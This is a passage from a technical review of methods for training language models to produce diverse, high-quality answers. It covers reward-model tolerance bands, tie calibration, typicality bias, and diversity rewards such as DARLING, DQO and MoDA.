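| 3 | 7.00 | 7.09 | 7.18 | 7.069 | 6.975 | 7.044 |
| 6 | 7.35 | 7.43 | 7.23 | 6.994 | 6.956 | 6.888 |

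All nine models gave more distinct answers than the instruct model, which averaged 5.57. At $\alpha = 25\%$, the setting in the main experiments, widening the band from 1 to 6 raised the count by 0.50 and lowered the MTBench grade by 0.17. At $\alpha = 50\%$, the same change raised the count by only 0.06.

The paper's text does not match its table on the effect of $\alpha$. According to the text, the count varies by at most 0.08 at any given $\epsilon$, but in the table it runs from 6.30 to 7.17 at $\epsilon = 1$. The text also states that $\alpha = 25\%$ always gives or ties for the best score. For distinct answers, this is true only at $\epsilon = 6$, and $\alpha = 50\%$ does better with both narrower bands.

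The amount of training data may explain the pattern. A narrow band leaves few pairs, and keeping a tenth of those leaves very few. Samuel and colleagues attribute the weaker results at $\alpha = 10\%$ to small training sets. If each run made one pass through its data, as the main runs did, the model with the smallest data set also had the fewest training steps, so some of the apparent benefit of a wide band could come from longer training. Runs with the same number of pairs at each $\epsilon$ would show whether it does.

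The evidence that wider bands lower quality is weak. The grades in the MTBench table span 0.25 points, less than the uncertainty of about 0.35 on a single grade. The grade does fall between $\epsilon = 1$ and $\epsilon = 6$ at every value of $\alpha$. Because all the models answered the same 80 questions, the differences between them may also be more reliable than the separate intervals suggest. But the paper reports two MTBench grades for the main OLMo model, 6.956 in the sweep and main results and 7.050 in the table of ablations. The gap between them is more than half the fall at $\alpha = 25\%$.

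The difference between the two printed grades also affects the case for having a band at all. Without a band, the model scored 6.890, 0.16 below one grade and 0.07 below the other. IFEval and Arena-Hard scores varied across the sweep by no more than their usual uncertainty.

The combination of $\epsilon = 1$ and $\alpha = 50\%$ deserves more attention than the paper gives it. It achieved 86% of the main setting's gain in distinct answers, with a slightly higher MTBench grade. Within this band, the higher-scoring answer should win at most 73% of the time by the reward model's estimate. For OLMo at least, a developer can make the band much stricter and keep more of the remaining pairs, with little loss of variety. The main experiments use the setting with the most distinct answers. Since the sweep reports the same tests as the main results, luck may have made that setting look slightly better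 than it is.

### Too narrow and too wide

A band that is too narrow can exclude whole kinds of answer. In the combat-sports example, a band of 0.3 admits two of the six pairs. One compares judo with boxing, and the other compares two boxing answers with the same diversity score, which gives the model nothing to learn. Wrestling does not appear because its reward is at least 1.1 points below that of every other answer. With a band of 1.2 it appears once, losing to judo, and it can win only when the band reaches 1.3. Near-duplicates often get similar rewards, so a very narrow band may admit mostly pairs whose tiny differences in diversity are noise.

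Numerical precision also limits how narrow the band can be. Skywork's model card reports scores for the apple answers from two software tools, and the correct answer gets 23.0 from one and 23.125 from the other. In the 16-bit number format that the first example uses, scores between 16 and 32 move in steps of 0.125. A band narrower than one step would admit only exact ties, and which answers tied would depend on rounding.

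A band that is too wide lets differences in quality affect the label. If the more diverse answer is also much better, the model can satisfy the preference by improving quality, as with DivPO's pairs. If the more diverse answer is much worse, DPO trains the model towards the worse answer.

These errors partly cancel if diversity and reward are unrelated within the band, but not if unusual answers tend to score lower. A developer can check by subtracting the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's in each final pair, then averaging the differences. If the average is well below zero, the pairs would train the model towards worse answers, even if every pair is within the band.

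Small differences can also add up. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) notes that a tolerance applied to pairs does not produce consistent groups. With scores of 1, 2 and 3 and a tolerance of 1, the first two tie and the last two tie, but 1 and 3 do not. In preference training, one pair might favour a 17-point answer over a 22-point one, and another might favour a 12-point answer over the 17-point one. Together they push the model towards favouring the 12-point answer over the 22-point one, a comparison the tolerance would have excluded. The quality floor limits how far this can go.

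### Calibrating a band with human ties

The Bradley-Terry rule has no outcome for a tie. In 1967 Rao and Kupper added one by assuming that a judge needs to perceive a minimum difference before naming a winner. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, build this rule into DPO. For a score gap $d$, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{higher answer wins}) = \sigma(d - \log\nu), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2-1)\,\sigma(d-\log\nu)\,\sigma(-d-\log\nu)$$

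The constant $\nu$ sets how readily judges declare a tie. Chen and colleagues assume that two equal answers tie half the time, which gives $\nu = 3$ and a minimum perceived difference of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. At a gap of 6, the probability of a tie falls to 0.7%.

These formulas suggest setting the band's width to the largest gap at which a tie is still the most likely verdict, which is $\log(\nu - 2/\nu)$.

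| How often people call equal answers a tie | Width of the band |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 2.9 |
| 99.5% | 6.0 |

By this standard, $\epsilon = 6$ is justified only if people almost always recognise when two answers are equally good, or if the reward model's score gaps are much too large.

Chen and colleagues found such exaggeration in models trained without ties. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic quality measure. They used the two translations furthest apart in score as a clear pair and the two closest as a tied pair. After DPO training on clear pairs alone, with $\beta = 0.1$, the rule with $\nu = 3$ correctly identified 87% of new clear pairs but only 33% of new tied pairs. Training on both kinds with the tie-aware loss changed these figures to 75% and 72%. It also reduced the standard deviation of the gaps between tied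 translations from 13.2 to 1.3.

This is the best argument for a wide band. Skywork-Reward-V2 was also trained only on pairs with a winner and a loser, so it may score equally good answers several points apart. A band of 1 would then miss many of them. The comparison is loose, though, because the gaps came from DPO-trained translation models, with ties defined by an automatic measure rather than by people.

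Training the reward model on ties may be a better remedy. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) does so with a similar extension of Bradley-Terry, but lists as a limitation the lack of human-labelled ties, which are expensive to collect.

With a smaller set of human labels, a developer can keep the existing reward model and calibrate only the tolerance, $\epsilon$. Deutsch and colleagues developed a method for this, called tie calibration, to evaluate automatic measures of translation quality. It tries every observed score difference as $\epsilon$, counts the pairs for which the resulting ranking or tie matches the human judgement, and selects the value with the most matches.

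On English-German translations, the best tolerance $\epsilon$ ranged from 0 to 15 across 17 measures, mostly because the measures use different scales. Even for a single measure, the best tolerance on one dataset did not always work on another. One measure's best tolerance changed by only 0.03 between the 2021 and 2022 English-German tests, but on Chinese-English, where the share of ties rose from 23% to 41%, the 2021 tolerance worked poorly in 2022. A tolerance calibrated on factual questions may therefore be wrong for stories.

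Too many ties are also a problem. *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?* (2024) warns that if people call every pair in a task a tie, the best $\epsilon$ can grow to cover the whole range of scores. It pools all tasks to find one tolerance for each measure.

When a developer builds diversity pairs, including a clear difference by mistake can teach the model to prefer a worse answer, whereas leaving out a tie only wastes a pair. The developer would therefore do better to choose the widest band in which people judge, say, 80% of the pairs to be ties than to maximise overall accuracy. Deutsch and colleagues define this share as the precision of ties and note that developers can tune $\epsilon$ for such a measure.

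A developer can also set the tolerance using ordinary preference labels, by grouping pairs of answers by reward gap and asking people which answer in each pair is better. The tolerance is then the widest gap at which people prefer the higher-scoring answer no more than about 60% of the time. About 400 comparisons per group would estimate each group's preference rate to within 5 percentage points. However, an even split can mean that the two answers are equally good or that people disagree strongly about them.

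Using a single $\epsilon$ also assumes that the reward model is equally reliable on every pair. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) criticises standard reward-model training for treating all pairs alike even though the gap in quality varies, and proposes margins that adapt to each pair. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the reward as a probability distribution instead of a single number, which would let a developer set the tolerance based on the model's uncertainty.

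If the developer treats two answers as equal whenever their estimated reward distributions overlap, the tolerance will be widest where the reward model is least certain, which is likely to be on unfamiliar answers. The most unusual answer could then be preferred because its quality is unknown. A safer rule would treat two answers as equal only if every plausible value of the quality gap between them is small, though it would discard many good unusual answers.

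## Can a reward model tell that two answers are equally good?

Quality floors and tolerance bands work only if the reward model gives similar scores to answers of similar quality. If it scores a good answer too low because the answer is unusual, the filter discards variety that the developer wanted. If it scores a flawed answer too high, that answer can enter a preference pair and be chosen for its diversity.

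### Questions with several right answers

The Ties section of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 102 questions that each have several correct answers. One question asks for a colour of the rainbow. The researchers wrote this section by hand with some help from AI models.

A model does well on Ties if it scores every correct answer higher than every wrong one, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

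ReDiPO's version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 81.2 out of 100 on Ties. That placed it tenth among the 21 top models that the paper lists, although it had the best overall result. The other three listed versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 scored between 67.4 and 72.9 on Ties. Two language models acting as judges had the highest scores (90.6 and 90.1), but another judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had the lowest (67.2).

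A model can pass this test and still give equally good answers very different scores. Suppose three correct answers score 23, 17 and 13, and the best wrong answer scores 2. The correct answers are up to 10 points apart, but the lowest is 11 points above the wrong one, so the model meets both conditions. With a tolerance of $\epsilon = 6$, a developer could not pair the answers that scored 23 and 13, although both are correct.

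The questions are also easier than most requests that call for variety, because their correct answers can all be listed, as with the colours of the rainbow. Nobody can list all the good backstories for a monster. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which studies reward models that use written criteria, leaves Ties out of its evaluation, as Thies and colleagues do.

### Twenty-five opinions on each answer

For open-ended requests, researchers have to ask people which answers are equally good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) did this on an unusually large scale. They took 50 prompts from Infinity-Chat, their collection of 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, and gathered 15 model-written answers to each. Twenty-five people rated each answer from 1 to 5. In a separate task, 25 people compared each of 500 pairs of answers and could call the two similar.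 The two tasks produced 31,250 labels.

The researchers then tested how well six reward models matched people's judgements of the pairs, by correlating the difference in reward between the two answers with people's preference between them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reward differences and the preferences put the pairs in the same order, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The six models averaged 0.20 across all 500 pairs and 0.09 across the 300 pairs that people most often called similar.

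Four of the six also appear in the RewardBench 2 results.

| Reward model | Ties score | Correlation, all 500 pairs | Correlation, 300 most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 86.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 83.2 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 82.6 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 81.8 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

All four did slightly better on Ties than ReDiPO's reward model, but their scores poorly predicted which open-ended answer people preferred. The best of the six reward models, one from the Tulu 3 family, had a correlation of 0.40. Scores based only on how predictable the text is to a language model had correlations of 0.31 to 0.46, higher than those of the other five reward models.

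Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models match human ratings less well when answers are similar in quality. The drop from 0.20 to 0.09 is weak evidence for this, because any imperfect measure looks worse over a narrow range. For example, a bathroom scale that is off by up to a kilogram ranks people of nearly equal weight almost at random, even though it ranks a mixed crowd almost perfectly.

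Rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model that scored two equally good answers 20.00 and 20.01 would look as bad as one that scored them 20 and 26, although the first pair would count as tied under almost any tolerance band.

The results for single answers also suggest that the range of human ratings matters. Across all answers, the reward models' scores had an average correlation of 0.33 with human ratings. When the researchers kept only the most similar 40% of answers to each prompt, the correlation was between 0.28 and 0.33, depending on how they measured similarity. When they instead chose the most similar 40% from all prompts together, it fell to between 0.10 and 0.16. Choosing from all prompts together leaves a narrower range of human ratings, which could explain the larger drop.

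For tolerance bands, the low correlation across all 500 pairs matters more than the drop. If the reward gap is a poor predictor of which of two decent answers people prefer, a narrow band needlessly discards many pairs, and the pairs it keeps may not be equally good. Reward models may still be able to separate good answers from rambling or off-topic ones, which is the main purpose of a quality floor. The six models did not include Skywork-Reward-V2, whose correlation could be higher.

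A researcher could test this more directly with the same data by taking the pairs that most people called similar, measuring each pair's reward gap in points, and checking whether the more unusual answer usually scores lower.

Infinity-Chat is better known for the claim that different language models give strikingly similar answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the published evidence does not establish this. Among pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still exceeded the original paper's similarity threshold of 0.8. They critique the similarity measures but do not address the human ratings.

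### Why good but unusual answers can score too low

One reason is annotators' preference for predictable text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call it typicality bias and represent it as an extra term in the reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x) + \text{noise}$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is how useful the answer really is, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability that a base model gives it, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. If $\alpha$ is above zero and two answers are equally useful, the one the base model is more likely to give gets the higher reward.

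To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. They then measured how strongly the more predictable answer in each pair tended to be rated more helpful, with predictability measured as the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word). The estimate was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, both ± 0.07.

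At $\alpha = 0.57$, if one answer's tokens are typically 2.7 times as probable as the other's, people prefer that answer 64% of the time. Some of this preference may be justified, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and the more predictable one may be easier to follow.

Even a modest bias can have a large effect after training. Among equally useful answers, the ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective becomes

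$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Without the bias, two good answers that start at odds of 6 to 1 keep those odds. With $\alpha = 0.57$, the odds become about 17 to 1 at $\beta = 1$ and about 160,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.1$. These figures assume that each answer is a single token, because the researchers estimated $\alpha$ from per-token averages. For longer answers, the effect depends on how the bias grows with length.

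Collecting more preference data would not remove the bias. As Skobelev and colleagues point out, a reward model that learned people's preferences perfectly would learn the bias too.

Reward models can also penalise the way a group of people writes. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared texts in African American Language with matching texts in White Mainstream English. On average, the reward models' agreement with human preferences was 4% lower for the African American Language texts, and the models frequently scored those texts lower than their mainstream counterparts. A developer who filters answers with such a model may remove a dialect along with the poor answers. ReDiPO would probably lose much of this variety earlier, when the instruct model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style.

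The harm is greatest for answers near a threshold. In the combat-sports example, wrestling scored 7.5, just above the quality floor of 7.48. If the reward model deducted another 0.57 points because wrestling was a less typical answer, its score would fall to 6.93 and the filter would remove it. That would leave judo as the only alternative to boxing and lose some of the variety the filter was meant to protect. The same penalty equals about a tenth of a tolerance band of 6, but more than half of a band of 1.

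Repeating a biased filter makes the loss worse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulates a filter that favours samples close to its reference data. When each round's filtered data replaced the old data, the rarest group disappeared in runs with 100 or 300 samples and nearly disappeared in runs with 500. When the filtered data was added to the old data instead, the group survived but became rarer.

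### Flawed answers that score too well

Reward models can also fail to penalise answers that break a task's requirements. In DivPO's keyword task, ArmoRM did not penalise answers that did not have exactly five words, so Lanchantin and colleagues had to set the reward for those answers to zero.

Without that correction, an eight-word answer could have scored as well as a five-word one and then been preferred for its diversity. Training on such pairs could teach the language model to ignore the limit. A program can check a word limit before the reward model scores anything, but many flaws are harder to define, such as a story whose ending contradicts its beginning.

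### Matching answers on length

Length can bias the scores for both quality and diversity. In a large set of short stories, Deshpande and colleagues found that the longer ones tended to have lower ArmoRM scores and lower entropy, their measure of diversity. Selecting for either measure therefore tends to favour shorter texts. GPT-4 Turbo is biased towards longer texts when used as a judge.

Their method, Diverse, not Short (Diverse-NS), controls for length when it builds preference pairs. The model first writes a five-sentence story that includes three given words. It then redrafts the story under extra instructions designed to reduce repetition. The redraft becomes the chosen answer and the first draft the rejected one, provided that the redraft

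- scores at least as high on ArmoRM as the median first draft
- scores higher than its own first draft
- has higher entropy than its own first draft
- differs from it in length by no more than five words.

The researchers generated 200,000 pairs of drafts for each of two models, kept the 3,000 with the largest gains in entropy, and trained each model on its own pairs with DPO. The chosen stories were on average 1.4 words shorter than the rejected ones, compared with 50 words shorter with DivPO.

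The table compares results on a list of unrelated words, 100 invented personas and new stories. The percentages are the share of words, names, cities or occupations that were different.

| Measure | LLaMA-3.1-8B, start | DivPO | Diverse-NS | OLMo-2-7B, start | DivPO | Diverse-NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated words | 45.8% | 45.9% | 49.1% | 61.4% | 60.8% | 63.3% |
| First names | 65% | 61% | 69% | 33% | 33% | 34% |
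| Cities | 33% | 31% | 42% | 31% | 30% | 27% |
| Occupations | 41% | 39% | 49% | 52% | 55% | 61% |
| ArmoRM score, stories | 0.1451 | 0.1495 | 0.1405 | 0.1435 | 0.1441 | 0.1464 |

Diverse-NS increased variety on most measures, although the gains were moderate and a difference of a few personas in 100 could be due to chance. According to the paper's text, only Diverse-NS raised the ArmoRM score above the starting model's on LLaMA, but the paper's table shows a small rise for DivPO and a small fall for Diverse-NS.

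The researchers also trained OLMo-2-13B on the pairs from the 7-billion-parameter model. Its personas became slightly more varied, but the share of different words in its lists fell from 34.2% to 32.6%.

To compare stories of different lengths fairly, Deshpande and colleagues ranked each story against those with the same number of words in a reference set of 800,000. On OLMo-2-7B, Diverse-NS still did better than DivPO on the diversity measures. They did not ask people to rate the stories, so the evidence on quality comes from the same reward model that selected the training data.

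The trained models wrote longer stories even though the stories in each training pair were matched on length. The researchers suspect that their filter kept too many pairs of long stories. Two stories in a pair can be equally long even if most stories in the training set are long.

Diverse-NS also doesn't isolate diversity from quality, because the chosen story must be better as well as more varied. But a developer could add Diverse-NS's length condition to ReDiPO without changing anything else. ReDiPO's pairs would then match on both reward and length, though the developer would have to discard some of them.

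### Answers that people disagree about

Even an accurate average rating can leave out differences that matter to users. Suppose every reader gives one story 3 out of 5, while half of them give another story 5 and the other half give it 1. Both stories average 3, so a single reward score based on the average would be the same for both.

Divisive stories may be more useful to a reader who can ask for more answers. If a reader has an even chance of loving each of three such stories, and these chances are independent, the probability of loving at least one is 87.5%. The same reader would love none of three stories that everyone rates 3. In practice the chances are rarely independent, because a reader who dislikes one strange story may dislike them all.

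An answer that appeals to a minority can fail the quality floor. If 30% of readers rate it 5 and 70% rate it 2, its average is 2.9, so a floor of 3 removes it.

Researchers can separate random error from real differences in taste only if each person rates the same answers more than once. Someone with unusual taste will tend to repeat an unusual rating, while a careless rater will often change it.

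Infinity-Chat's 25 ratings per answer show how much people differ, but they reveal little about any one person because the 2,296 participants supplied only about 14 labels each. All the participants spoke English as their first language, and about 85% were from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, so a broader group might disagree more.

Jiang and colleagues report that model scores match average human ratings less well when people disagree. For reward models, this result depends on how disagreement is measured. Among the 30 answers whose ratings were most spread out, as measured by entropy, the correlation between reward model scores and average human ratings was −0.07. Among the 30 answers for which the most people departed from the most common rating, it was 0.38, slightly higher than for all answers. With 30 answers, a correlation can easily be off by 0.3, so these figures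 are too imprecise to show whether reward models do worse on divisive answers.

When GPT-4o judged pairs of answers, its correlation with people's average preference fell from 0.24 across all 500 pairs to 0.03 across the 65% on which people disagreed most. Some drop is inevitable, because when people split evenly there is almost no average preference to match.

### Alternatives to a single score

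One option is to average the scores of several reward models. If their errors are independent, averaging four models halves the typical error. Averaging does not remove errors that the models share, and typicality bias is probably one of them because the models learn it from human preferences.

The developer can also choose how to combine the scores. An answer could pass the quality floor if any one model gives it a high score, which keeps more unusual answers but also more bad ones. Requiring a high score from every model has the opposite effect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues cite Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), who argue that a single reward model cannot adequately represent diverse preferences. Separate models for different groups of people would address that problem more directly than several models of the same average reader.

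Another option is a rubric, a list of written criteria that a judge applies to each answer. A rubric for the combat-sports question might require only that the answer name a real combat sport and stay on topic. Boxing, judo and wrestling would then get the same score, however familiar they are. Criteria for a story are harder to write, and requiring "clear" or "natural" prose could bring back the preference for typical text.

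General criteria may not help much. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate answers either for overall quality or separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The correlation with human ratings was 0.43 for overall quality and 0.33 with the separate criteria. For Prometheus, a smaller judge, the separate criteria did slightly better (0.27 against 0.25). Neither rubric was specific to the prompt, so more detailed ones might still help.

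A third approach is to model who prefers what. The developer could then keep an answer that one group of readers rates highly even if its overall average is low. Jiang and colleagues note that much existing work relies on categories chosen in advance, such as demographics, personality or culture, and argue for modelling individuals to avoid stereotypes. Modelling individuals requires far more than 14 labels per person, or a system that asks users what they want.

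Training such a system can itself cause collapse. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a baseline trained with reinforcement learning asked all eight users the same three questions on a medical reasoning task. One user wanted technical depth, another analogies and a third step-by-step examples. The baseline had learned a fixed sequence of questions, so it could not discover these differences.

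## What happens when diversity is itself rewarded?

DivPO and ReDiPO use diversity to label preference pairs. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes a new group of answers at every step, so a developer can instead reward each answer for differing from the rest of its group. An answer that has become too common loses its bonus at the next step. The risk is that the model learns to produce whatever earns the bonus, including unusual nonsense.

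Most of the methods in this section use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to a prompt, and GRPO compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$a_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The result, $a_i$, is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

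### Adding, multiplying or setting a floor

Suppose a group contains an ordinary good answer (A), a good and fairly unusual one (B) and a bad but very unusual one (C). The table combines quality $q$ and diversity $d$ in three ways. Under the floor rule, an answer earns its diversity score only if its quality is at least 0.6.

| Answer | q | d | Add | Multiply | Floor at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
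| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| Group average | | | 1.15 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

All three rules put B first, but only the floor ranks A above C. Adding the scores puts A below the group average, so training makes it less likely, while C is exactly average and is neither reinforced nor discouraged. Multiplying them also puts A last, because A is a near-duplicate and keeps only a tenth of its quality score. With the floor, training favours both good answers, A and B, and makes C less likely.

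Adding the two scores can give the right order if the developer chooses the weight on diversity well. In this example, any weight between 0.25 and 0.82 ranks B first, A second and C third. That range depends on the spread of both scores, which varies by prompt. The floor is much less sensitive to the weight. Even with a weight of 100, A earns 10.9 and C still earns 0.2.

Multiplying quality by diversity has a different weakness, because the ranking depends on the zero point of the reward score, which is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every quality score changes the products to 0.19, 0.90 and 1.14, so the bad answer ranks first. Subtracting 1 instead makes every quality score negative and changes the products to −0.01, −0.10 and −0.76, so the least diverse answer ranks first.

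Small errors in the reward score matter most near the threshold, as with ReDiPO's floor. An answer with quality 0.61 and diversity 0.95 would receive 1.56 and beat B, but one with quality 0.59 and the same diversity would receive only 0.59.

### Multiplying quality by a learned measure of difference

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, propose DARLING (diversity-aware reinforcement learning), which multiplies an answer's quality score by its diversity score. To measure diversity, they trained a classifier on NoveltyBench's human labels that can handle longer texts. It sorts a group of answers into kinds, and an answer's diversity is the share of the other answers of a different kind. In their example, two of four jokes about programming play on the double meaning of "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the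 three other jokes, so its diversity is 2/3. The remaining two jokes each differ from all the others, so their diversity is 1.

DARLING multiplies a diversity score, scaled to between 0 and 1, by the reward model's raw quality score, so its ranking depends on where the raw score's zero lies. Suppose seven of eight answers correctly name Canberra as Australia's capital and one names Sydney. Each correct answer has a diversity of 1/7 and the wrong one has a diversity of 1. If the reward model scores them 20 and 5, the products are 2.9 and 5, so the wrong answer ranks higher. The problem disappears when a program scores correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0. Multiplying then works like a quality floor, because a wrong answer's product is 0 however unusual it is.

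Li and colleagues trained two instruct models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, on 10,000 ordinary user requests with eight answers per request. The 70B model is much larger than most in this literature. They used GPT-4o to judge quality on AlpacaEval 2 and on the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | Distinct answers, NoveltyBench |
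|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, start | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| 8B, DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 4.34 |
| 8B, GRPO on quality alone | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| 8B, the same without dividing by std | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| 8B, DARLING but dividing by std | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| 8B, DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |
| 70B, start | 44.6% | 17.7% | 2.95 |
| 70B, GRPO on quality alone | 73.3% | 89.7% | 2.31 |
| 70B, DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 4.26 |

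On the smaller model, DARLING roughly preserved the starting diversity, while GRPO with a quality-only reward removed more than half of it. On the larger model, DARLING raised the diversity count by 44%.

Much of DARLING's benefit depends on a second change, which is to subtract the group's average reward without dividing by its standard deviation. When eight answers are almost equally good, that division turns tiny differences in score into large advantages, so the model learns from noise. Dropping the division helped GRPO trained on quality alone nearly as much as adding the diversity reward did. Against that stronger baseline, DARLING's lead on the smaller model is 2.6 points on AlpacaEval and 0.7 on Arena-Hard. Its lead in diversity remains large.

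Multiplying the quality and diversity scores rather than adding them made little difference. After Li and colleagues put both scores on a common scale, the additive version reached 53.2% on AlpacaEval and 69.2% on Arena-Hard, and produced 5.23 distinct answers. They prefer multiplication mainly because it needs no mixing weight.

The classifier that gives the reward and the one that counts distinct answers were trained on the same human labels, so they may make the same mistakes. One printed example also shows variety that a user might not want. The prompt was a request for one shop to try for a leather wallet, with no reasoning needed. The original 70B model named Amazon four times. After DARLING, it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but it gave several lines of reasons each time.

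Competition mathematics suits the method better because a program can check the answers. Averaged over four contests, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 26.9% of problems on one attempt after DARLING and 23.4% after GRPO that rewarded only correctness. With 128 attempts per problem, it solved 61.0% of problems at least once after DARLING and 53.4% after GRPO. For a 14-billion-parameter version, DARLING beat GRPO by 1.9 points with one attempt and 10.2 points with 128.

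Other teams have found smaller benefits on open-ended requests. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, trained Qwen3-8B with DARLING and drew 64 answers per NoveltyBench prompt. Quality rose from 90.5 to 93.6 out of 100, but the number of distinct answers rose only from 18.1 to 20.5, within the margin of error. They used different training prompts and a different reward model. Some quality scores may have been negative, since they centred the quality gate for a related method on −5. DARLING multiplies quality by diversity, which favours repetition when the quality score is negative.

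### Rewarding the volume of a set

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, use a score for the whole group. Their method, DQO (diversity quality optimisation), turns each answer into an embedding of length one and records the similarity of every pair in a matrix. The diversity score is the matrix's determinant. For two answers with cosine similarity $s$, it is

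$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & s\\ s & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - s^2$$

For two answers, the determinant of their similarity matrix is the squared area of the parallelogram that their embeddings span. Two paraphrases with a similarity of 0.95 score 0.10, and two loosely related answers with a similarity of 0.3 score 0.91. With more answers, the determinant is a squared volume.

The determinant also avoids a flaw in average distance, which can be high even when answers form tight clumps. Suppose four answers form two pairs of exact duplicates, with a similarity of 0 between the pairs. Their average distance is 0.67. Four different answers that all have a similarity of 0.4 to one another have an average distance of 0.60, so a model rewarded for average distance would learn to repeat two answers. The determinant is 0 for the duplicates and 0.48 for the four different answers. Chen and colleagues saw this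 happen when they trained models to recommend a city to visit and drew 100 answers from each. The model trained on the reward alone recommended one city again and again, the one trained with average distance mostly recommended two, and the one trained with the determinant recommended the widest range.

DQO adds the logarithm of the determinant to the sum of the answers' rewards:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x,y_i) + \alpha \log\det L$$

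Here $L$ is the similarity matrix for the $k$ answers and $\alpha$ is the weight on diversity. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so this also multiplies quality and diversity. Chen and colleagues describe each answer as an arrow whose direction represents its meaning and whose length grows with its reward. The arrows span the largest volume when they are long and point in different directions.

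A single exact duplicate makes the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity, which would wreck training. Chen and colleagues therefore add 1 to each number on the matrix's diagonal. For two answers, the determinant becomes $4 - s^2$, which ranges from 3 for duplicates to 4 for unrelated answers. They also credit each answer with its own contribution by comparing the determinant with and without it. In a group of two, this is $\log 1.5$, or 0.41, for a duplicate and $\log 2$, or 0.69, for an unrelated answer. DQO divides rewards by their observed maximum during training, so at $\alpha = 1$ an unusual answer in a group of two can make up for a quality gap of up to 0.28 on that scale.

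On Dolly, a set of general instructions, DQO raised the share of distinct four-word sequences across ten answers from 0.64 to 0.69. The average reward rose from 5.65 to 5.92 for one answer and from 8.39 to 8.74 for the best of ten. On GSM8K, accuracy on one attempt was almost unchanged (76.3% against 76.8%), while the share of problems with at least one right answer in ten rose from 87.9% to 91.2%.

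The paper's table shows a trade-off between quality and diversity. At $\alpha = 2$, the share of different four-word sequences reached 0.82, but the reward of a single answer fell to 5.42, below the 5.65 of the model trained on reward alone. The paper nevertheless describes improvements in both quality and diversity over a wide range of $\alpha$.

### A separate floor for each prompt

DARLING and DQO have no quality floor. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds one in a method called MoDA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment). Before training, a frozen copy of the starting model writes five answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The floor is

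$$\tau = s_{\min} + c\,(s_{\max} - \bar{s})$$

where $s_{\min}$, $s_{\max}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the lowest, highest and average of the five scores and $c$ is a constant. If the scores are 14, 16, 17, 18 and 20 and $c$ is 0.5, the floor is 15.5.

Unlike ReDiPO's percentage floor, this floor lets the same answers pass if every score rises by the same amount. However, it depends heavily on the worst of the five answers. If the 14 had been a 4, the floor would have dropped to 6.5. The five scores stay fixed throughout training, so the model's later answers can't lower the floor.

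In each training step the model writes six answers, each under a different label in its instructions ("You are role 1" and so on). An answer's total reward has three parts:

- **Quality.** This is positive above the floor and negative below it, and it levels off for scores far from the floor.
- **Diversity.** An answer above the floor earns half the cosine distance to its nearest neighbour among the other five. An answer below the floor earns nothing here.
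- **Penalties.** The model loses reward for answers longer than 512 tokens, for switching language, and for bad formatting or mentioning its role label.

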